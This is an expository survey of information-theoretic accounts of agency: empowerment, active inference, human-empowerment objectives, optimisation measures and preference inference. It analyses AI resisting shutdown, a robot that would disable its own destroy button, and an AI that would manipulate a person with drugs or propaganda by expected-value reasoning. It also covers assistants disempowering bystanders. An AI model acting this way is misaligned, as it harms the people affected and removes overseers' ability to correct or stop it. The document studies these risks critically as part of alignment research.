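Here I(A; O) is the mutual information between actions and observations, which is the average number of bits an observation gives about the action that led to it. The maximum is taken across all probability distributions p(a) over actions.

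Suppose a robot on a grid can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is. In open space, its five actions lead to five different cells, so its empowerment is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. In a dead end, three of the actions run into walls, so the robot can only stay or go back, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Over two steps, it can reach 13 cells from open space (3.70 bits) but only 3 from the end of a corridor (1.58 bits).

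Randomness in the outcomes of actions reduces empowerment. If one button lights a lamp 90 per cent of the time and another lights it 10 per cent of the time, the agent's empowerment over the lamp is 0.53 bits. It stays at 0.53 bits once the agent knows these rates perfectly, whereas the expected information gain falls to zero. If both buttons light the lamp half of the time, the choice of button makes no difference, so empowerment is zero even though the lamp is as unpredictable as possible.

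Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that the measure concerns what an agent could do. An agent driven by empowerment calculates the capacity available from each situation it could move to and chooses the situation with the highest, rather than picking actions at random to demonstrate its influence.

An agent's empowerment depends on which observations count. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense the box's position, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by including in the formula a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future the agent seeks to control.

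Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) propose in *Agent-centric learning* that an agent should select its own knowledge. In Minecraft, an agent seeking control over its surroundings might build a perfect wooden fortress, which is useless once the agent moves to a desert. Their agent would instead collect building techniques that it can recombine in many predictable ways. They haven't tested the idea, and it still requires someone to decide what counts as a different piece of knowledge.

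### Keeping options open

In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a related idea in the language of physics. They simulated objects subject to an extra force,

F = T ∇S,

where S is the entropy of all the paths that the system could follow over a fixed period. The force pushes in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and T sets its strength. In their simulations, a particle moved to the middle of a box and a cart balanced a pole upright. One disc used a second disc to free a third from a narrow tube, which Wissner-Gross and Freer compared to an animal using a tool. In another simulation, two discs pulled a string together to bring an object within reach. Nobody had programmed these tasks as goals.

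The demonstrations show that seeking varied futures can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. But an upright pole is merely easy to tip any way, and the formula doesn't favour any particular direction. The demonstrations also don't show that ordinary matter behaves this way, because a real pole falls over unless something works out its possible futures and pushes it accordingly.

An example from Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, shows how keeping options open can conflict with using them. A small maze has cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. A sign elsewhere in the maze shows which arm has the cheese. An agent that enters either arm is trapped there and keeps getting the same result. The table gives the agent's empowerment one step ahead.

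| Situation | What the agent can bring about next | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The sign, or an arm with an unknown result | 1 bit |
| After reading the sign | The sign, the cheese or the shock | 1.58 bits |
| Inside an arm | The same result again | 0 bits |

Wilson and colleagues use this to argue that knowledge increases control, since reading the sign turns two distinguishable choices into three. The same figures also show that empowerment is incomplete as a final goal. An agent that wanted only to keep its empowerment high would read the sign and then stay there forever, because taking the cheese would reduce its empowerment from 1.58 bits to zero.

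Options are still useful to an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need to do, which is why Zhou and colleagues value empowerment as a form of preparedness. But an agent eventually has to give up some options to achieve anything. Wilson and colleagues report Polani's example of a footballer who could send the ball anywhere but, in front of an open goal, has only one choice worth making. The number of available kicks doesn't explain the footballer's preference for scoring, which must come from something else.

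### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle treats perception and action as ways of keeping surprise low. Surprise here is –log2 p(o), the log loss of the agent's own model on an observation o. The agent usually can't calculate it exactly, because that would mean adding up every hidden cause that might have produced the observation. It can instead work with a quantity called variational free energy, which *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* writes as

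F = D(q(s)‖p(s|o)) – log p(o).

Here q(s) is the agent's current belief about the hidden causes s, and p(s|o) is the belief it should hold after the observation o. KL divergence is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprise.

Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 1/4. It believes the street is wet with probability 3/4 if it rains and 1/4 if it doesn't. A wet street then has a probability of 3/8, which is a surprise of 1.42 bits. If the agent sees a wet street but keeps its belief in rain at 1/4, its free energy is 1.60 bits. Raising that belief to the correct value of 1/2 reduces the free energy to 1.42 bits, the minimum for a wet street. To lower it further, the agent has to see something else, such as a dry street, which has a surprise of 0.68 bits. It can do that by going somewhere sheltered.

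Active inference, the theory of action built on this principle, chooses actions by their expected free energy. One way to write it is

G = –(expected information gain) – (expected value of log2 P(o)),

and the agent prefers actions with a low G. P is a distribution over observations that describes what the agent wants to observe. Wilson and colleagues explain that such an agent has no separate reward function, because its desires take the form of these prior probabilities.

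In the maze, suppose P assigns 1/2 to cheese, 1/8 to a shock and 3/16 to each of the two things the sign can show. Their surprisals are 1, 3 and 2.42 bits. Entering an arm has an average surprisal of 2 bits and provides no useful information, so G is 2. Reading the sign has a surprisal of 2.42 bits but provides 1 bit of information, so G is 1.42. The agent therefore reads the sign first, even if it looks only one step ahead, and then goes to the cheese.

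Without the information term, the agent would have gambled on an arm. It would also gamble if P assigned 5/8 to cheese and 1/8 to each other outcome, because G would then be 1.84 for an arm and 2 for the sign. The preferences therefore determine both what the agent seeks and how much it will give up to learn something.

### The dark room

One objection to minimising surprise is that the best policy would seem to be sitting in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who raises this objection, as saying that the room's limited appeal shows that perception and action must be for more than reducing surprise. The robot that points its camera at a blank wall raises the same worry.

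Friston and his colleagues reply that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that an animal's model includes beliefs, some produced by natural selection, that it will not run short of sugar or water. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1/4 to being fed and active, and 1/1,024 to being hungry in the dark. The first then has a surprise of 2 bits and the second has 10, however steady and quiet the room is. A bat has a different model and might find the dark room unsurprising.

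This answers the objection, but it does so by putting the animal's goals into its model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that adding prior preferences moves the minimum of free energy. An agent without them does best when its model fits its surroundings, while an agent with them also needs its surroundings to match what it prefers.

The preferences can't simply be accurate predictions. An animal that has been hungry for most of its life has good reason to predict more hunger, but it still looks for food. Natural selection gave animals beliefs that favour survival. For a machine, somebody has to choose the preferences or the process that produces them, and the instruction to minimise surprise doesn't help with that choice.

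### Three agents looking for food

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compare active inference and empowerment with the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for the variety of its future paths. The version they tested rewards only variety in the agent's own actions. An agent receives 2.32 bits per step for choosing among five moves with equal probability, and nothing for always making the same move.

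The grid has 25 cells, with food sources in opposite corners. Each step uses a unit of energy, and food restores it. Food comes and goes at random, and the agent has to visit a source to see whether it has any. An agent that runs out of energy can't move again, so it has no variety left. This gives the maximum occupancy agent a reason to stay alive. It wanders between the sources when it has plenty of energy, but accepts a more predictable route to food when it is hungry.

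The active inference agent's behaviour depends on how strictly it follows its calculations. The strictest version survived for about 4,900 steps on average but spent 99.8 per cent of its time at one food source. The loosest explored most of the grid and survived for about 540 steps. The table compares the maximum occupancy agent with the active inference version that had the most similar lifespan.

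| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent at a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The empowerment agent also stayed near one source. It looked only five steps ahead, and the sources are eight moves apart, so it couldn't take the other one into account. Looking ten steps ahead would have required evaluating nearly 10 million sequences of actions in each situation, instead of 3,125. The other two agents could plan about 100 steps ahead, so this part of the comparison is better evidence about how much computation empowerment requires than about how an agent maximising it would behave.

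Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also varied the active inference agent's penalty for death. Each penalty implies a prior preference for being dead, where 1 means that the agent prefers death as much as any other state.

| Cost of death | Implied preference | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Prefers being nearly dead to being well fed, unless it follows its calculations very strictly |
| 100 | 0.37 | Looks for food when hungry and explores when full |
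| 1,382 | 0.000001 | Survives much longer, but uses little of the grid |

They used a cost of 100 in the main comparison, although their model elsewhere gives death a preference of one in a million. That middle value produced the most interesting behaviour, which is a reasonable basis for choosing it in an experiment. The result also shows that an active inference agent's behaviour can depend heavily on one number that the theory leaves open.

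The maximum occupancy agent didn't need this number. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote see this as a sign that goal-directed behaviour can emerge without anyone encoding a goal. That seems right for survival, at least where death ends all choice. But the agent returns to food only to keep wandering, and anyone who wanted it to carry food from one corner to the other would have to add that goal.

### Does universal AI seek power?

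Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that the most capable reward-seeking agents also maximise a form of empowerment. They start with Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions, and add a penalty of λD(π*‖ζ) to its objective. Here D(π*‖ζ) is the KL divergence between the optimal policy π* and ζ, the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. Setting λ to 0 gives the original Self-AIXI.

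They then turn to variational empowerment, which replaces an exact calculation of empowerment with an approximation. A second model tries to work out from the outcome which actions the agent took, and the better its guesses, the higher the value. Hayashi and Takahashi use π* as the true distribution of actions and ζ as the guess. This gives

variational empowerment = empowerment – (sum of D(π*‖ζ) over the steps considered).

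As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the subtracted term falls to zero. The paper concludes that an agent that becomes optimal also maximises its variational empowerment.

The conclusion is stronger than the derivation supports. Removing the subtracted term makes variational empowerment equal to empowerment, but it doesn't make empowerment large. Suppose a narrow corridor gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and a hall with a thousand exits gives 0.9. An agent that maximises reward chooses the corridor, where it has few options, and it can learn to predict its own behaviour there perfectly. Hayashi and Takahashi also acknowledge that the penalty may have no effect on the agent's choices when the optimal policy always takes the same action.

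The paper contains no experiments, and its argument assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, that the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and that it can approximate empowerment. The penalty also refers to the optimal policy, which the agent doesn't know while it is still learning.

Other researchers have explained power-seeking as a means to reward, since resources and freedom of action help with most tasks. Hayashi and Takahashi add that an agent could seek power for its own sake. They imagine two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one of which gives the agent more control. An agent that valued empowerment would choose that region, even though the short-term reward gives it no reason to prefer either. They warn that even an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity could seek power in this way.

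This is a good argument against adding a large empowerment bonus to a capable agent. A switched-off machine has zero empowerment, so the bonus would give the agent a direct reason to resist being switched off. The same argument is weaker evidence about AIXI, which would value control only as far as it expected control to bring reward.

### Empowering a person

Some researchers propose that an AI should maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own. The advantage of this approach is that the AI wouldn't need to know what the person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant learns without human feedback, by estimating whether its actions would let a person complete more tasks more quickly. In tests where another language model simulated the programmer, the method increased the share of programming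 problems solved at the first attempt. These tests can't show whether real users would keep their skills or come to depend on the assistant.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports the first large-scale evidence from real conversations that AI assistants can disempower their users. It warns that training assistants to satisfy users in the short term may unintentionally encourage behaviour that disempowers those users in the long term. This is a reason to look for a different objective, although the paper's concept of empowerment is broader than channel capacity.

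Channel capacity can also be high when a person can do nothing they care about. Suppose a hospital patient can have one of two control panels. The first has ten switches for coloured lamps, which can make 1,024 patterns, so it provides 10 bits. The second has four buttons that reliably bring food, water, a blanket or a nurse, so it provides 2 bits. An assistant that maximised the patient's empowerment would choose the first panel.

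Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this kind of mismatch can be arbitrarily large. They also examine "goal revelation", the number of bits that someone watching events would learn about the person's goal. Suppose a fault makes each of the four buttons bring the wrong item, and the patient keeps pressing the button for what they want. The items that arrive still reveal which button the patient pressed, so goal revelation stays at 2 bits even though the patient never gets what they asked for.

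If a person is likely to attain each of many goals, then goal revelation and empowerment must also be above a certain level, but a high value of either doesn't guarantee that the person can attain any goal. In simulations of random environments, the three quantities were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure a person's power by the goals they could attain. For each possible goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, reduced for delay. The person's power is

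log2 Σ C(g)²,

summed over all possible goals. The square favours reliability. Two goals that the person can attain for certain give 1 bit of power, while four goals with a 50 per cent chance each give 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham's measure takes human mistakes into account. Suppose a person picks the option they want from a menu of two 95 per cent of the time, and makes more mistakes as the menu grows. In their model, the best menu then has about 18 options, whereas an assistant maximising channel capacity would offer as many as possible. Their assistant would also ask for confirmation once before obeying if the person gives the wrong order one time in ten and delay matters little.

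The assistant needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. Heitzig and Potham want the goals to cover every state of the world, so that the designer doesn't have to guess what a particular person wants. But the score depends on how finely the list divides those states. They also warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and goal lists, and the assistant might then wrongly calculate that it had empowered people.

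### When one person's gain is another's loss

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how helping one person affects others nearby. On a grid of 25 cells, an assistant moves boxes to help a simulated user reach a series of goals, while a bystander pursues its own goals. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less influence over its future than with an assistant that acted at random.

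The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout the assistant ended up standing on the bystander's goal. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner where the user's goals never appeared, and the assistant left it there. Being able to freeze the bystander most affected assistants that inferred the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the empowerment calculation already included random movement by the bystander.

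Maximising empowerment was therefore less harmful than inferring goals in these tests, especially when the assistant was powerful. It still disempowered the bystander in more than a quarter of layouts, because the objective gave no weight to anyone except the user. The grids were small and the simulated people never changed their behaviour in response, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office or a hospital.

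Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts in which helping only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Counting both people equally is a choice. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do.

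Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that protects those who have least. If person h has I(h) bits of power, the total is

–log2 Σ 2^(–ξ I(h)),

where ξ sets how strongly the formula resists inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a total of 1 bit, while people with 3 bits and 1 bit have a total of 0.68. With ξ = 2, taking one person's last bit of choice can't be justified by giving three others, who start with 1 bit each, any amount of extra power. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from explicit axioms, but the designer still has to accept those axioms and choose ξ.

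They also work out how such a robot would treat its own off switch. It would usually let people pause it, unless it expected them to do so too often or thought its help was too valuable to interrupt. But for most settings of the model, it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose the power its help gives them. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that this is undesirable, since the robot would disable the button only when doing so increased human power, as measured by its own model. But if that model overestimated how much the robot was helping, the robot could disable the button when people had good reason to press it.

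## Goals expressed as codes

Somebody has to give Heitzig and Potham's assistant a list of the goals a person might have. Other researchers have looked for a general way to describe goals in bits. Such a description might let an observer tell how strongly a system pursues a goal, or work out the goal from the system's behaviour.

### Bits of optimisation

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how small a target a system hits. One ranks the possible outcomes and finds the share that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. Its optimisation power is

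log2 (1 / share).

Suppose a van driver can choose among 1,024 routes and wants the shortest. Finding it takes 10 bits of optimisation. The 32nd shortest route is in the best 1/32, so finding a route at least that short takes only 5 bits.

The calculation needs a preference ordering. If the driver wanted the longest route, choosing the shortest would score 0 bits, because every route would be at least as good. The calculation also needs a measure over outcomes. Counting routes treats them as equally likely, but if a driver who chose without thinking would take the shortest route a quarter of the time, choosing it scores only 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this choice of measure explicit with a default distribution, which describes what we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

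The number of bits doesn't reflect how much is at stake. Suppose 1,023 of the routes are equally good and the other crosses a collapsed bridge. A driver who avoids the bridge scores about 0.001 bits, because a random choice would almost certainly avoid it too.

One commenter objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts. A program that draws 1,024 routes at random and keeps the shortest will usually reach about 10 bits without any planning. Another commenter pointed out that climbing a single hill and finding the highest of many hills can score the same, although the second needs a better search. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring results, not effort, since a problem hard for one mind may be easy for another. He doesn't equate these bits with intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

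Yudkowsky also uses code length to decide when it is worth saying that something has a goal. Stating the goal should shorten the description of events by more than the statement's own length. After 30 coin tosses, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, which would make the result count as 30 bits of optimisation. But specifying that sequence takes 30 bits, so the claim does not make the overall description any shorter.

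### Utilities as code lengths

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) replaces the ranking with a utility function and shows that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising an expected code length. Suppose a plot of land can hold a pile of timber, a frame or a finished house, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Raising 2 to the power of each utility gives 1, 2 and 4, and dividing each of these by their total gives probabilities.

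| State of the plot | Utility | Probability | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber | 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 bits |
| Frame | 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 bits |
| House | 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 bits |

Each unit of utility shortens the code by one bit. The expected code length is therefore log2 7 minus the expected utility, so any action that raises one lowers the other.

The probabilities in the table represent the plot owner's preferences, not the owner's beliefs about what will happen. The owner tries to make the world fit the code, whereas a forecaster would revise the code to match what happens. Active inference also represents preferences as prior probabilities.

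Let M be the distribution in the table, and let A be the distribution of outcomes that a particular action produces. Since log2 (1/M(x)) equals log2 (1/A(x)) plus log2 (A(x)/M(x)), averaging over A gives

expected code length = H(A) + D(A‖M).

The first term is the entropy of the outcome, and the second is the KL divergence from the target. Suppose the owner can hire a reliable builder, who always finishes the house, or an erratic one, who leaves timber one time in seven, a frame two times in seven and a house four times in seven.

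| Builder | Entropy | KL divergence | Code length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2 |
| Erratic | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 | 1.43 |

The erratic builder matches M perfectly but is the worse choice. Making the world resemble M is therefore the same as maximising utility only if every option has the same entropy. Wentworth suggests equalising the entropies by adding random events to the description of the world. Suppose there is always a lottery with three possible results, whose probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The erratic builder follows the result and the reliable one ignores it. The plot and the lottery together then have an entropy of 1.38 bits whichever builder the owner hires. If the extended target gives the three lottery results equal probability, the KL divergence is 1.01 bits for the reliable builder and 1.58 bits for the erratic one, so the reliable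 builder is now the better match as well as the better choice.

The construction works equally well for the opposite goal. If timber has a utility of 2 and a house has 0, timber gets a probability of 4/7, and demolishing the house shortens the code. One can write any utility function over a finite set of outcomes in this form, so the equivalence gives no reason to adopt one goal over another. The number of bits is also arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by 10 changes no decision but makes each difference in code length ten times as large. The equivalence also doesn't imply that an agent should seek a world that is easy to describe in general, because the preferred outcome has a short description only in a code built from the goal.

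A utility without an upper limit can't be converted directly into code lengths. If each paperclip is worth 1 and there could be any number of them, the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on have an infinite total, so they can't be turned into probabilities. Code lengths also can't fall below zero, while the utility can keep rising. Wentworth replies that one can treat the infinite case as the limit of finite ones. If there can be at most n paperclips, a world with k of them takes about n + 1 – k bits to encode. As n grows, all of these lengths grow without limit, but a world with five paperclips always takes 2 bits fewer than a world with three, so one can still compare worlds by the differences in their code lengths.

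This works for comparing definite outcomes but doesn't help when the expected utility is undefined, which de Blanc showed can happen when utilities are unbounded.

### Agents and devices

Wentworth's method starts with a known goal, but in *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask when it is useful to describe a system as having a goal. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining something by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Physics is the better explanation for a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the curve of its path. For a thermostat, the two kinds of explanation are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is much simpler to describe as wanting to win at Go than by listing the huge set of numbers that make it up.

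Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses the best actions for some utility function and occasionally makes mistakes. The observer averages the predictions of all the devices on one list and all the agents on another. If the devices together gave the observed behaviour a probability of D and the agents gave it G, and the observer started with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

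G / (D + G).

Each bit by which the agents' log loss is lower doubles the odds in favour of an agent.

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to the cell in front of the triangle and to the triangle's last move. Each agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the log loss in bits.

| Movement | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
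|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Changes its target on the way | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device, with 92 per cent probability |

The triangle that took 66 steps still counts as an agent because its balloon was hard to reach, and simply reacting to walls would be unlikely to get it there. The random triangle is hard to describe under any explanation. Each of its moves is a choice among four, which takes 2 bits, so 100 moves need about 200 bits.

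The results also depend on what the observer puts on the lists. For the triangle that changed its target, Orseau and colleagues used agents that can switch goals. With agents that keep a single goal, the log loss would have been 132.9 bits, and the same movements would have looked like those of a device. The triangle that turned at walls might have looked more like an agent if the list of goals had included avoiding walls.

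Including every program, weighted by length as Solomonoff did, would avoid the need to choose a short list of devices. But the full list contains a program that takes any goal and works out how to achieve it. If this planner takes 500 bits, describing an agent as a device takes at most about 500 bits more than describing it by its goal, however long anyone watches it. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for their running time. Their formalism doesn't penalise agents for planning, so this could make almost everything look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting each bit of the goal's description twice. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends on how heavily the observer penalises planning, and the observer can't determine the right penalty by watching the system.

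*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) examines to what extent a system can be seen as optimising a goal. Suppose a mouse can turn left or right and finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, even though the cheese keeps changing sides. Someone who knows only where the cheese is and how often the mouse finds it needs 0.72 bits on average to record each turn, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows neither. Assuming that the mouse seeks cheese therefore saves 0.28 bits a turn, and would save a full bit if the mouse always succeeded.

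### Goals that are simpler than the behaviour

Any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. A rock, for example, is optimal for a utility function that rewards lying still. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed a definition of goal-directed intelligence under which achieving such a goal does not count as intelligence. The definition compares the complexity of the goal with the complexity of the behaviour needed to achieve it.

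A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ0‖ζ) + g.

C measures complexity by combining program length, memory used and the logarithm of time taken. ζ0 is a standard prior that favours simple environments, and the KL term penalises beliefs that differ from it. Suppose the goal takes 100 bits, the beliefs take 20, and the simplest policy that does as well takes 180. The policy being measured then has a goal-directed intelligence of 180 − 100 − 20 = 60 bits.

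A utility function that rewards one exact behaviour must contain a description of that behaviour. It is therefore about as complex as the policy, which leaves g close to zero. Winning at chess is different, because a short program can recognise checkmate but playing well takes far more work.

Limits on computing matter here because, without them, a short program could search for the best policy for any computable goal and beliefs. Even a brilliant chess player would then seem to have done little that its goal didn't already specify. Kosoy did find a way to define the measure without accounting for computing, by using priors that no program can compute. But in the discussion of *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, she says she expects a later measure of this kind to be only a toy model unless it accounts for computing.

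Kosoy contrasts her measure, g, with the Legg–Hutter score because changing the reference machine alters g by at most a constant. This prevents the extreme reversals that Leike and Hutter found, though a large constant could still change the ranking of two agents with similar values of g. An observer also has to choose how much weight to give each computing resource.

### Separating values from mistakes

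People are harder to describe than chess programs because they often fail to do what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's policy as

π = p(R).

R is a reward function that represents the person's values. The planner p turns those values into actions, and includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer rewards from behaviour, and usually assumes that the planner is close to rational. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could infer without that assumption.

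Suppose a woman sets her alarm every evening for 6 a.m. and switches it off every morning. Most people would say she wants to get up early but gives in when she is sleepy. The table compares this with four other explanations.

| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Getting up early | Plans sensibly, but gives in when sleepy |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Does what she does, whatever the reward |
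| Greedy | 1 for whatever she does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | –1 for whatever she does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed | Not getting up early | Treats every reward as its opposite, then acts like the ordinary planner |

All five predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so watching her for longer can't help. Any reward function fits any behaviour if one chooses the planner to match. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI acting on a reward it inferred this way could do very badly. Whatever it does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

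Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, isn't enough to resolve this kind of ambiguity. Running any explanation's planner on its reward produces her behaviour. Suppose the shortest explanation takes 10,000 bits. A program can use it to generate her behaviour and then build the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy explanation with a few more instructions. If these instructions take 50 bits, each of the three explanations takes at most 10,050 bits. Reversing the ordinary explanation also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity barely distinguishes her values from their exact opposite.

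The length of an explanation depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the single symbol 0 and all the others are extremely long. They assume a reasonable language, in which basic operations are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

Counting computing time doesn't remove the problem. The indifferent planner can run as fast as the behaviour itself because it ignores the reward, and a small change to the programs makes the other two nearly as fast. Another suggestion, requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex, would exclude the three degenerate explanations, but it could still allow a mixture that uses the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy explanation in the rest.

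### Could the ordinary explanation still be the shortest?

The proof shows that degenerate explanations are close to the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the ordinary explanation is much longer, and they give several arguments for this. The ordinary explanation has to specify the exact strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate compared with wine. People from different cultures judge rationality differently, and one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. Nobody has found a simple procedure that recovers people's values from their behaviour.

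One critic replied that these arguments show only that the ordinary explanation is complex, and that it could still be the shortest. A person's behaviour is also complex, and the shortest way to generate it might be to describe their values and biases. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the ordinary one. The critic added that a similar argument would undermine physics, since one could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that ever happens.

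Armstrong answered that physicists mainly need to predict events, and that an observer who knows a person's behaviour in every situation can already do this. Splitting the behaviour into values and mistakes also means specifying which choices are biased and by how much, which requires extra bits unless there is a simple way to calculate it from the behaviour. He also thought that a couple of bits would rule out the three degenerate explanations, but that others almost as bad would take their place.

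The critic is right that the conjecture remains unproved, but the reversed explanation is a problem even if the ordinary one is the shortest. If reversing both the reward and the planner adds 5 bits, a simplicity prior makes the ordinary explanation 32 times as probable. This ratio isn't useful evidence, because it depends on the language in which the explanations are written. Switching to another reasonable language can easily change the difference in length by 5 bits, and might make the reversed planner the shorter of the two.

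Kosoy has suggested a different solution. She conjectured that if an agent is intelligent enough by her measure, its behaviour determines its goals well enough for an observer to act on them, because the measure penalises contrived rewards. She later wrote that her formal statement was probably false, though another version might work. Even if one does, someone would still have to show that people are intelligent enough by her measure for the conjecture to apply to them.

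### Assumptions about what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values or rationality that behaviour alone can't confirm. They think these assumptions can be simple. People often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they already share some of them.

A common assumption, called noisy rationality, is that people make random mistakes but choose better actions more often. It works well when mistakes are random. It would suggest that the woman with the alarm prefers to stay in bed, because she makes the same choice every morning. Other researchers assume particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimate their strength together with the person's values. This could recover her wish to get up early, but only if the assumed biases include the right one. Orseau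 and colleagues' test also relied on such assumptions, since every agent wanted one of four balloons and pursued it almost rationally.

Armstrong points out that speech is also behaviour. If an observer asks her and she says she wishes she had got up, the observer still has to assume that she is sincere and understands her own wishes before treating her words as evidence of what she values.

Looking inside the decision-maker could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win his money, or she may have the opposite goal of letting him win to flatter him. Suppose she is following one of two programs. The first calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates her chance from Bob's confident behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs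 call in this hand, but reading the one she follows shows which goal she has.

This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else, and a brain has no labels. In a comment on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would solve the problem. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless there were also a way to translate the model into beliefs, preferences and biases.

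An AI also needs assumptions about which behaviour counts as evidence, because it may be able to change what people do. Suppose an AI is 99 per cent sure it knows what a person wants and can provide 10 units of it. It could instead use drugs or propaganda to make the person pursue something much easier to satisfy, while still providing 9.5 units of the original goal. If the AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the new goal is part of what the person really wants and is worth 100 units, the expected value of manipulation is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.4, so it would manipulate the person. Armstrong and Mindermann can describe this as overriding the person's values, since the new behaviour serves the original reward badly, but the behaviour is equally consistent with the person having wanted the new goal all along.
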